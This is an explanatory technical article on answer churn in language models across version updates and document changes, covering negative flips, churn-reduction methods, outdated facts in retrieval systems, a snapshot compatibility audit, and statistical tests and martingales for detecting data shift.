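A new release of a language model may change the training data, the training method and the model's size at once, so studies of releases measure the combined effect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of its results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

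| Update and test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Of those, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |

The first row covers 3,000 questions. The new Qwen model missed 365 that the old one had answered correctly, but it scored 2.1 points higher overall because it also answered about 428 that the old one had missed. Even Gemma, which improved by 14 points, missed a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

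The exam figures are high partly because the models were weak at this test. They had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 got only 41.5% right. Answers tended to flip on questions where the old model had been less confident. There was much less room for churn on GSM8K, where Qwen 2.5 got about 91% right, and the same is true for stronger models. If a new model gets 95% of a test right, negative flips can't exceed 5% of the questions.

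Sheng and Lu recorded one answer per question, always taking the most probable next word. In normal use, most language models choose words partly at random, so a single answer may not be typical. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and compared how often the old and new versions were right. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but by Cacioli's criterion, performance got reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. The second figure is close to Sheng and Lu's 12.2% (365 of 3,000).

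The criterion is lenient because it counts a change of two answers in ten, and a question that a model gets right half the time can easily vary that much by luck. But on 84% of the changed questions, the share of right answers moved by at least 40 percentage points. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that the number of questions that got worse was no higher than shuffling could produce. Swapping the labels turns a loss into a gain of the same size, so this test mainly checks whether losses and gains balance, and it doesn't show that the losses were noise.

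For the Llama update, Cacioli compared the repeated answers with single ones. About 25% of the changes seen in single answers were within the noise, and single answers missed about 42% of the reliable changes. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives conflicting totals for this pair.

Asking the same questions repeatedly controls for randomness in answering, but not in training. A full no-change control would mean training Qwen 2.5 again from scratch on its original data, which is very expensive. Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat. Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the same tasks with the same procedure. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, accuracy was 72.7% for Llama 1 and 72.9% for Llama 2, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. Llama 2 had more training data and could read longer texts. Telling how much of the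 10.3% was due to chance would require repeated fine-tuning runs on each version.

### Changes in web training data

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the web, and that supply is changing in two ways. First, websites are restricting access to their text. A site can ask automated crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, or forbid them in its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* and found that within a year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

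The effect seems to depend on the subject. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the restricted sites. General knowledge hardly suffered, but performance in biomedicine declined when they left out major publishers. These are average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers.

The other change is the growing amount of AI-generated text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on real text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents will leave it out 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample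 can't reproduce it. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers keep their old data. When the researchers added each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it, the models stopped getting worse with each generation. They also proved that, in a simple linear model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if synthetic data replaces real data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation level if the data accumulates. However, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers probably do something closer to accumulation, so a sudden collapse looks unlikely, but adding more web text may bring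 smaller gains than it used to.

### Reducing churn and what it costs

One remedy is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models so that their random differences partly cancel out. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data and found negative flips on 6.4% of images. Replacing each model with an ensemble of 16 networks cut this to 1.7%, but increased the number of parameters from 12 million to 187 million. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) point out in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that the old model has to be an ensemble too, so the method can't help a company that has already deployed a single model. The method in *ELODI* (2022) is meant to give a single network the same benefit, but engineers still have to train the ensembles first.

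An ensemble averages out only what differs between its members. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging five networks trained on the same sample of records barely changed churn between samples on eight of their nine datasets. Giving each network its own sample, a method called bagging, cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy, but took five times as much computation to train. This suggests that most of the churn on those datasets came from the choice of records rather than the random starting values.

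Distillation is cheaper to run. Engineers train the new model to match both the correct answers and the old model's outputs:

loss = (1 − α) ℓ(f(x), y) + α ℓ(f(x), f_old(x))

When α is 0, this is ordinary training, and when it is 1, the new model copies the old one. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training this way is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. Yan and colleagues put extra weight on the cases that the old model got right. In their experiment with twice as many images, this reduced negative flips from 4.0% to 2.9%, but it also removed about a quarter of the accuracy gain from the extra data.

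Results for language models depend on how good the old model was. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to follow the old model's predictions where the new model predicts the wrong word. For the Llama update, negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. But when the old model could solve only 3% of mathematics problems, the method lowered the new model's accuracy from 30% to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases, but they didn't test for this.

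Another option is to keep both models. Adam and colleagues use the new model's answer only when the new model is more confident than the old one. This adds no negative flips beyond those the new model would make on its own, but the company has to run two models. Using some of the old model's answers can also lose improvements. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three trials, overall accuracy rose clearly in one, stayed the same in another and fell slightly in the third.

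All of these methods assume that the old model's right answers are still right. Adam and colleagues explicitly assume that the old and new data come from the same distribution. After the change in return policy, for example, the old model might give a 5% probability of "yes" to a customer asking about a return after three weeks. The answer in all the new training records is yes. With α at 0.6, distillation sets the target probability of "yes" at 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 5% = 43%, so a new model that fits its target perfectly will still answer no.

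## What happens when the documents a system searches change

A retrieval system's answers can change when its documents change, even if its model stays the same. Lewis and colleagues deliberately caused such changes by replacing one version of Wikipedia with another. In ordinary use, documents arrive, change and go out of date a few at a time, and the effect on answers depends on how the search works.

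### From a question to an answer

Most systems prepare their documents in advance, a step known as indexing. Software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector too, and the system compares the question's vector *q* with each chunk's vector *d*. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

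cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The system keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores (the "top k"), adds them to the prompt with the question, and a language model writes the answer. An older method, BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

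Because the system uses only the top *k* chunks, a new document can change an answer by displacing one of them, without contradicting anything. Suppose the customer support assistant uses the top three chunks, and a customer asks whether opened headphones can be returned. The company has just published a blog post about holiday returns.

| Chunk | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
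| Returns page, introduction | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| How to print a return label | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| Blog post about holiday returns (new) | 0.79 | none | 3 |
| Exceptions, including opened headphones | 0.77 | 3 | 4 |

Before the blog post was added, the model's input included the exception, and the model answered no. The exception now ranks fourth, too low to be included in the input. The introduction says customers can return most items within 30 days, so the model will probably answer yes.

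In vector search, a chunk's score depends only on the chunk and the question, so new documents can push old ones down the list but can't change the order of the old ones relative to each other. (BM25 is different, because a word's weight depends on how many documents contain it.) Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured this displacement by running 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, adding about 1,980 more, and running the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results stayed in the top 50, in the same order. With one type of index, this share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the query.

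An average of 80% is expected if the new documents were as relevant as the old ones. They made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so they would take about 20% of the places.

Changing the search method disrupts results more than adding documents does. When Wang and colleagues ran the same queries with three embedding models, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and they ranked the shared results quite differently.

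### Edits that should and shouldn't change an answer

*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) tests whether a system's answers change when, and only when, they should. It uses 300 questions from each of five datasets, four about company finances and one about invented people and places, and makes 11 kinds of change to the documents, the retrieved text or the search settings. A typo or an irrelevant sentence should not affect the answer. If an edit contradicts the original fact, the system should give the new fact or point out the conflict.

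Over about 28,500 trials, the system violated these expectations 4.9% to 10.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and whether the edit came before or after retrieval. Contradictory statements caused the highest failure rates, 12% to 28%. Even moving the boundaries between chunks by half a chunk, which changes no facts, caused failures in 7% to 11% of trials.

Chance probably explains only part of this, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly in all ten trials with the documents, and incorrectly without them. But the system normally passed just one chunk to the model, so displacing that chunk could remove all the evidence. Retrieving more chunks, using a stronger model or having a language model re-rank the results fixed 43% of the failures the researchers tried to repair.

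Standard quality scores for retrieval systems missed many of the failures. One such score measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer, so a wrong answer can still score well if the retrieved text is wrong too.

### Why search confuses an old fact with its replacement

Companies often add a new version of a document without removing the old one. One page then gives customers 14 days to return an item, and another gives them 30. The question "How long do I have to return this?" contains neither number, and the pages use almost the same words, so the search system gives them almost the same score. Tiny differences in wording then determine which page ranks first.

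*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated version of a fact above the current one, using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The search system stored every version of each fact. On 468 test questions about the current version, vector search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and BM25 did so 59% of the time. Most of the facts had two versions, so ranking them at random would have done about as well.

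Software can't reliably spot an update by its similarity to a stored fact and then overwrite the old version, because a contradiction can look more similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase does. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared texts with two alternatives, a faithful rewrite in different words and a near-copy with one fact altered. The embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original in 99.6% of 8,327 tests. The design favours the near-copy, which shares most of its wording with the original, but revised policies and manuals often do too. Even after special training, the model placed the faithful version closer only 29% of the time.

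Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found a much narrower gap in a smaller set. Average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements, so similarity still doesn't help software tell them apart.

### How models handle outdated text

When a search returns both versions, the language model has to choose between them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10,000 questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Models were given three passages, one containing the current answer. The table shows the share of fully correct answers when the other two passages were only on a similar subject, and when one of them gave an outdated version of the fact.

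| Model | Two unhelpful passages | One unhelpful, one outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% |

The passages carried dates, and the prompt gave the current date and told the models to prefer the latest information. The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With only the current and outdated passages, Llama 70B scored 90% when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last, while Qwen scored 42% and 70%. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that an obsolete statement does more harm than an unrelated one of the same length. Whenever replacing the unrelated statement with the obsolete one turned a right answer wrong, the model's new answer was the obsolete value.

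How often systems answer with the outdated fact varies widely. *TASK Memory* (2026) revised half of a set of stored facts and then asked models about them, using plain BM25 search for retrieval. Qwen3-8B gave the old value 53% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 14%. In Yadav's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model gave outdated answers to 15–40% of questions when it had to answer and 5–30% when it could decline.

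Outdated documents can also override what a model already knows. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that this happened at rates of 17% to 91% for open models on questions about law, software and policy. When the researchers replaced the outdated document with the current version on 87 medical questions, no correct answer became wrong. The models could use retrieved text, so the errors came from the outdated content. Much of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and the strongest current ones probably do better.

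### Version-aware remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep outdated facts out of answers. Most published results come from researchers evaluating their own methods on tests they built themselves.

The simplest approach is to give newer documents a higher score. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) scores documents by similarity, age, the reliability of their source and their links to other documents. Using all four cut the share of outdated top results from 35% to 13%, but using only similarity and age cut it further, to 7%.

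Date weighting penalises old pages even when they are still correct. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, it reduced the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current page also fell, from 87% to 70%. Re-sorting the results by date avoids that loss but leaves the old version in the prompt. When Murshed sorted the top two results this way, the current version came first 92.5% of the time, yet one of the two models tested answered less accurately than without the sorting. In another comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every question, but only one removed outdated versions from the rest of the results. When the models saw no dates, accuracy differed between the two methods by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for the other.

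A stricter approach is to stop retrieving a fact once a newer one replaces it. Yadav's company develops MemStrata, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "return period", "is" and "14 days". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system marks the old one as expired and leaves it out of searches. The old text stays in the store, so anyone who needs it gone for privacy reasons must still delete it.

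Replacing outdated facts works only if the software recognises that two statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's test, a system that matched full names and overwrote the old version ranked the current fact first 97% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 17%, while a system with a list of alternative names reached 78%. Yadav had a similar problem with MemStrata, which replaced about 97% of outdated facts written to a simple template, but whose fact extraction worked on only about 44% of a messier set. Yadav considered that set flawed and left it out of the results. Murshed also tested products built by others and found that one, Graphiti, marks outdated facts as invalid but does not use those marks in its default search.

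Sometimes the user wants the old version of a document. A programmer might ask about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, although the setting first appeared in version 2.1. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven for such a question, because the setting appears only in the later pages. Their system labels each chunk with its document and version, identifies which version the question concerns, and searches only that version. It also compares consecutive versions and stores the differences, because otherwise no single page would show when a feature was added.

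In *Ingest-Time Fact Compilation for Cost-Efficient and Reliable Question Answering over Revised Corpora*, Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026) propose applying fixed rules about drafts, revisions and deletions once, when documents arrive, and storing a single current record for each fact.

| Remedy and builder | Builder's own test | Ordinary retrieval | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and other signals (Xu) | Outdated top results, 60 questions on invented policies | 35% | 13% |
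| Retiring old facts (Yadav) | Outdated answers when the model had to answer, 90 template scenarios | 15–40% | 0–3% |
| Version labels and stored differences (Stuhlmann and colleagues) | Correct answers, 869 questions on software manuals | 34–58% | 84–94% |
| Resolving revisions on arrival (Wild and colleagues) | Exact answers, 30 trials on invented records | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The evidence is strongest for the version labels. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested them with four language models and saw a similar gain on British legislation, from 21–26% to 68–75%. A simple filter by version label provides most of the benefit. With one model, it scored about 86%, compared with 41% for ordinary retrieval and 94% for the full system.

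The perfect score in the last row mainly shows that reading a finished record is easy, because Wild and colleagues gave the model one finished record in that condition and 64 unsorted rows in the other. They separately tested the step that rewrites source text into facts and found that the source did not support about 2.4% of the facts drawn from Federal Reserve press conferences. A system that stores such an error will repeat it whenever someone asks about that fact.

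### The Snapshot Compatibility Audit

In all these tests, the researchers knew which facts had changed, but when a collection grows by a huge number of web pages, nobody knows in advance which answers should change. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) presents the Snapshot Compatibility Audit, which measures how many more answers change than chance would produce.

Ning and Li used FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, in an index divided into seven parts called shards. The system could search one shard in the old state and all seven in the new state. The model (DeepSeek V4 Flash), the prompt and the search method stayed the same, and the model always received eight documents. The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Ning and Li fixed the selection and analysis in advance.

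The model answered each question twice in each state, and the two answers from the same state serve as the no-change control. Retraining isn't necessary because the model never changes. Ning and Li also ran every search twice and got identical documents, so the differences between repeated answers came from the model alone. However, *RAGOps* (2025) notes that approximate search methods and tied scores can make repeated searches return different documents. Testers then need to repeat the search as well as the answer.

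Write O₁ and O₂ for the two old answers to a question, N₁ and N₂ for the two new ones, and s for a similarity score that is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Agreement within states is

w = ½ [s(O₁, O₂) + s(N₁, N₂)]

and agreement across states is

c = ¼ [s(O₁, N₁) + s(O₁, N₂) + s(O₂, N₁) + s(O₂, N₂)]

The excess churn is the average of w − c over all questions. Because disagreement is 1 minus agreement, this equals the average disagreement across states minus the average disagreement within them.

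One question was about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer. With one shard, the model answered "The Devastator" both times, and with seven shards it answered "The Executor" both times. The two answers within each state match, so w = ½(1 + 1) = 1. None of the four pairs across states match, so c = 0 and the question scores 1, the maximum.

Now suppose the second new answer had been "The Devastator" as well. Then w = ½(1 + 0) = ½ and c = ¼(0 + 1 + 0 + 1) = ½, so the score is 0. One answer changed, but the two new answers also differ from each other, so two answers per state give no evidence that the documents caused the change. If each state had produced one of each answer, w would be 0 and c would be ½, for a score of −½. Ning and Li keep these negative scores because they cancel the positive ones that chance produces.

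They decided whether answers matched in two ways. The first compared the text after removing trivial formatting differences. By this strict test, 74.8% of repeated answers differed even when the documents hadn't changed. The second used a language model to judge whether two answers stated the same fact. The judge saw all of a question's answers, including those from two further conditions (no search, and three shards), but wasn't told which state each came from or which answer was correct.

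By the judge's labels, answers differed 21.1% of the time across states and 10.9% of the time within them, an excess of 10.25 percentage points. A tester who asked each question only once per state would have attributed about twice as much change to the new documents. Under the strict comparison, the excess was 6.4 points (81.2% minus 74.8%).

To estimate the uncertainty, Ning and Li drew 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculated the excess. They did this 50,000 times. They kept each question's answers together because comparisons that share an answer are not independent. The table gives the results by the judge's labels for this test and two smaller ones.

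| Test | Excess churn (points) | 95% interval | Change in exact-match accuracy (points) | Stable flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.25 | 7.2 to 13.4 | −1.5 | 40 of 400 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.5 | +1.25 | 5 of 200 |
| Natural Questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.75 | 4.0 to 14.25 | +3.0 | 6 of 100 |

The TriviaQA effect is much smaller, and its interval nearly reaches zero. The model was also far more consistent on those questions: its repeated answers differed only about 3% of the time. The last row shows a repeat of the test on 100 of the original questions with a different DeepSeek model. Ning and Li planned this replication only after seeing the main results, but they chose the questions without regard to the earlier answers.

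Accuracy barely changed in the main test because gains and losses nearly cancelled. Ning and Li paired each old answer with a new one, giving 800 pairs. In 46 pairs, an answer that matched the reference was replaced by one that didn't, and in 34 the reverse happened. In another 155 pairs, the two answers stated different facts but neither matched the reference, so these changes didn't affect accuracy.

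The scoring method partly explains this. Exact matching marks a long answer wrong even if it contains the right name, and only about 15% to 17% of answers passed. A less strict measure of accuracy would probably have detected some of the hidden changes.

### Stable flips and the limits of the audit

A stable flip is a question on which the two old answers agree, the two new answers agree, and the old and new answers differ. The 40 stable flips in the main test account for 10 of the 10.25 points. Some of them may be due to chance, so they don't show that the new documents permanently changed exactly 10% of answers. A model that picks between two answers at random has a 1 in 8 chance of producing a stable flip, regardless of the documents. Because repeated answers differed 10.9% of the time, chance alone could produce up to about 11 stable flips in 400 questions. The overall excess doesn't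 have this problem, because it includes the negative scores.

Most answers stayed the same even though almost all the retrieved documents changed. On average, only 1.19 of the eight retrieved documents were the same in both states, and for 28% of questions none were. (If the shards are of similar size and relevance, displacement by new documents should leave an average of 8/7, or 1.14.) Questions with stable flips shared slightly fewer documents than the rest, but Ning and Li found no clear relationship between overlap and flipping, and they can't say which document caused a particular change. For six questions, the answer changed when the index grew from one shard to three, then changed back when it grew to seven.

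The audit always added the shards in the same order, and a different set of pages might have produced more or less churn. A sevenfold expansion is also far larger than most routine updates, and the test added documents but never revised or removed any. Both models came from DeepSeek, and both datasets were in English. Searching also didn't help on average, since the main model scored higher on exact matching with no documents.

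No human checked the judge's labels, but Ning and Li had an OpenAI model relabel 50 of the questions, and it agreed with the original judge on 95.7% of pairs. On that sample, the excess was 9.5 points with the original judge and 11.0 with the OpenAI model, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model, although both models could share the same mistakes.

Excess churn also counts improvements and losses alike. With one shard, the model said it didn't know who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, but with seven it correctly named Polly Walker. The model was also asked for the top three horses in the Grand National, with no year given. The old answers listed the 2013 result and the new ones the 2019 result, which may be no better or worse.

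## How to detect a data change and estimate its damage without labels

Engineers know when they have retrained a model or added documents, but a system's inputs can change without warning. The correct answers (labels) needed to detect a loss of accuracy often arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until the labels arrive, the monitoring team has only the inputs and the model's outputs. The team can use these to test whether the inputs have changed, but it can't estimate accuracy without assuming what kind of change occurred.

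### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test compares a reference sample of old inputs with a sample of recent ones. It measures the difference between them and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. A team that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% will get a false alarm from about 5% of tests on unchanged data.

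The simplest approach is to test each feature separately. For a numerical feature such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of messages below each length in the old and new samples and takes the largest gap. If 60% of old messages but only 45% of new ones have fewer than 50 words, the gap at 50 words is 0.15.

With 100 features, tests at the 5% level produce about five false alarms on unchanged data. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But testing features one at a time can't reveal a change in how they combine. Suppose half of all messages are about refunds and half arrive at weekends, with no link between the two. If all the refund messages start arriving at weekends and all the others on weekdays, both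 shares are still half and neither test detects the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs instead. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two inputs a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|²/σ)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. For m old inputs x and n new inputs x′, the estimate is

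MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out pairs in which i = j. MMD² is the average similarity among old inputs, plus the average among new inputs, minus twice the average between old and new. If those averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If the data haven't changed, it should be close to zero. To get a p-value, testers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original data did.

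Testers can also train a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They split both samples in half, train the classifier on one half and test it on the other. If the distributions are the same, it should do no better than chance. With 100 old and 100 new messages held out, chance alone would give about 100 correct labels, and the probability of 120 or more is about 0.3%. Engineers can also read the messages that the classifier most confidently labels as new to get an idea of what has changed.

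The last approach is to run both samples through the deployed model and compare its outputs. A classifier with ten categories produces ten probabilities for each input, so testers can run one KS test per category, each with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.5%. This requires no extra model, and ten numbers are much easier to compare than thousands of pixels. This approach misses any change that doesn't affect the model's outputs.

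### Which detector works best?

In *Failing Loudly*, an influential early comparison of detection methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of photographs (CIFAR-10). They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one category, and varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. The table shows the share of these shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

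| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's outputs worked best overall. The domain classifier did badly with few images, probably because it has to learn the difference between the old and new data from half of them. Every method was much better at detecting large shifts than small ones. With 100 images, the output tests detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

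*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) closely reproduced several of these results and found big differences between the datasets. With 1,000 images, the three methods it tested detected every combined change to images and categories on the digits, but only about 60% on the photographs. Both versions of the KS test missed all adversarial changes to the photographs, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a model, and MMD detected only 7%. All three methods looked at pixels, which adversarial changes barely alter. In the original study, tests on the model's outputs detected 83% of adversarial changes across the two datasets.

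MMD has done poorly in other comparisons too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that KS tests detected up to 90% of the days with a shift, compared with up to 46% for a domain classifier and almost none for MMD with its default kernel. The simulated shifts affected single features, which favours KS tests. For medical images, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark in which output tests and domain classifiers beat MMD. The paper still avoids domain classifiers because engineers would have to train a new one for every batch of images.

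Output tests are therefore a reasonable default for a classifier, but no ranking of detection methods holds in every setting. A team can check its own detector by applying realistic changes to old data and counting how many inputs it takes to detect them.

### Why daily tests need a sequential method

A team that runs a test at the 5% level every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first month is 79%. A Bonferroni correction for 365 tests would make each test much less sensitive, and its guarantee would cover only that year. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any ordinary test repeated forever will eventually raise a false alarm.

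*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms while monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. A standard test, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A sequential method raised them on 3%.

False alarms can also harm the model if each one restarts its training. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026), more false alarms were associated with significantly higher error in 26 combinations of model, dataset and detector, and with lower error in only two.

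### A test martingale, step by step

One way to detect a change is a test martingale, which works like a gambler betting that the data has changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and the bets are fair if nothing has changed, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that works with any prediction model.

First, software gives each new input a score *v* for how unusual it is. A score that needs no labels is the distance to the nearest training example. The software then converts the score into a p-value by ranking it among all *n* scores so far, including the new one:

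p = [number of scores larger than v + u × (number of scores equal to v)] / n

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If new inputs are unusually far from the training data, p tends to be small.

To bet on small p-values, the software multiplies its money by 1.5 − p after each input. The average of 1.5 − p over all values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so the bet is fair on unchanged data. Four messages might give these results:

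| Message | p | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.38 |

The software raises an alarm when the money reaches 100. On unchanged data, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, the chance of ever reaching c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). If a change confined p-values to between 0 and 0.5, the money would typically grow from 1 to 100 in about 21 messages.

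The new inputs might instead be unusually close to the training data, which makes p-values large. Vovk and colleagues therefore divide the money equally between three accounts. They use the first to bet on small p-values and the second to bet on large ones with the multiplier 0.5 + p, and they leave the third unbet. Before each bet, the software takes 1% from every account and shares it equally among them. This gradually returns money to a strategy that has been losing, and the total is still a fair game.

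One test of the method used data on white wines, then switched to red. With a threshold of 100, the distance score typically raised an alarm after 29 red wines. A score based on a random forest's errors in predicting wine quality, which requires labels, took 70 red wines.

During a long period without change, the bets tend to lose money, and a martingale that has fallen to 0.001 takes a long time to recover. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by adding a new unit of money before each observation:

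Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (growth of the martingale at step t)

It has a weaker guarantee. If the data doesn't change and the alarm threshold is c, the first false alarm will come after at least c observations on average. With 1,000 messages a day and a threshold of 100,000, that is at least 100 days on average.

### Monitoring text, and data that depends on time

The distance score fixes in advance what counts as unusual, which is difficult for text because it can change in many ways. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor keep learning what to bet on. At each step, the monitor trains a classifier to separate earlier texts from recent ones and uses it to score the next text. It wins the bet if this score is higher than the average score on a fixed set of texts from before any change. In theory the guarantee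 holds only as this set grows large, but in the paper's tests 30 texts were enough to control false alarms.

A test of the method used an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, with notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones. In one version, a language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the notes and doctors' edits. The results suggested that doctors were restructuring drafts or removing unnecessary content less often after the update. That version was slower than one using embeddings, but the hospital's AI team found it more useful for deciding what to do.

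The guarantee for a test martingale also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information if nothing has changed. Many data streams don't satisfy this, since today's weather resembles yesterday's and customers may ask different questions at weekends. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a martingale to monitor forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of runs, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data that they had not corrupted. Some real changes may have occurred, but it also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. The forecasting model was constantly adapting, and the alarms affected how it adapted. When Han and Qu gave the same monitor independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 run out of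 60.

For this reason, Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitoring system on data without a change before trusting its guarantee. A company could also run its monitor over a past period with no known problems and count the alarms.

### Detecting a shift is not the same as detecting harm

Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from angles between 0° and 175°, then tested it on photographs of the same objects taken from the other side. Their tests for data shift easily detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The tests even detected a harmless shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, apparently because the handwritten sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right.

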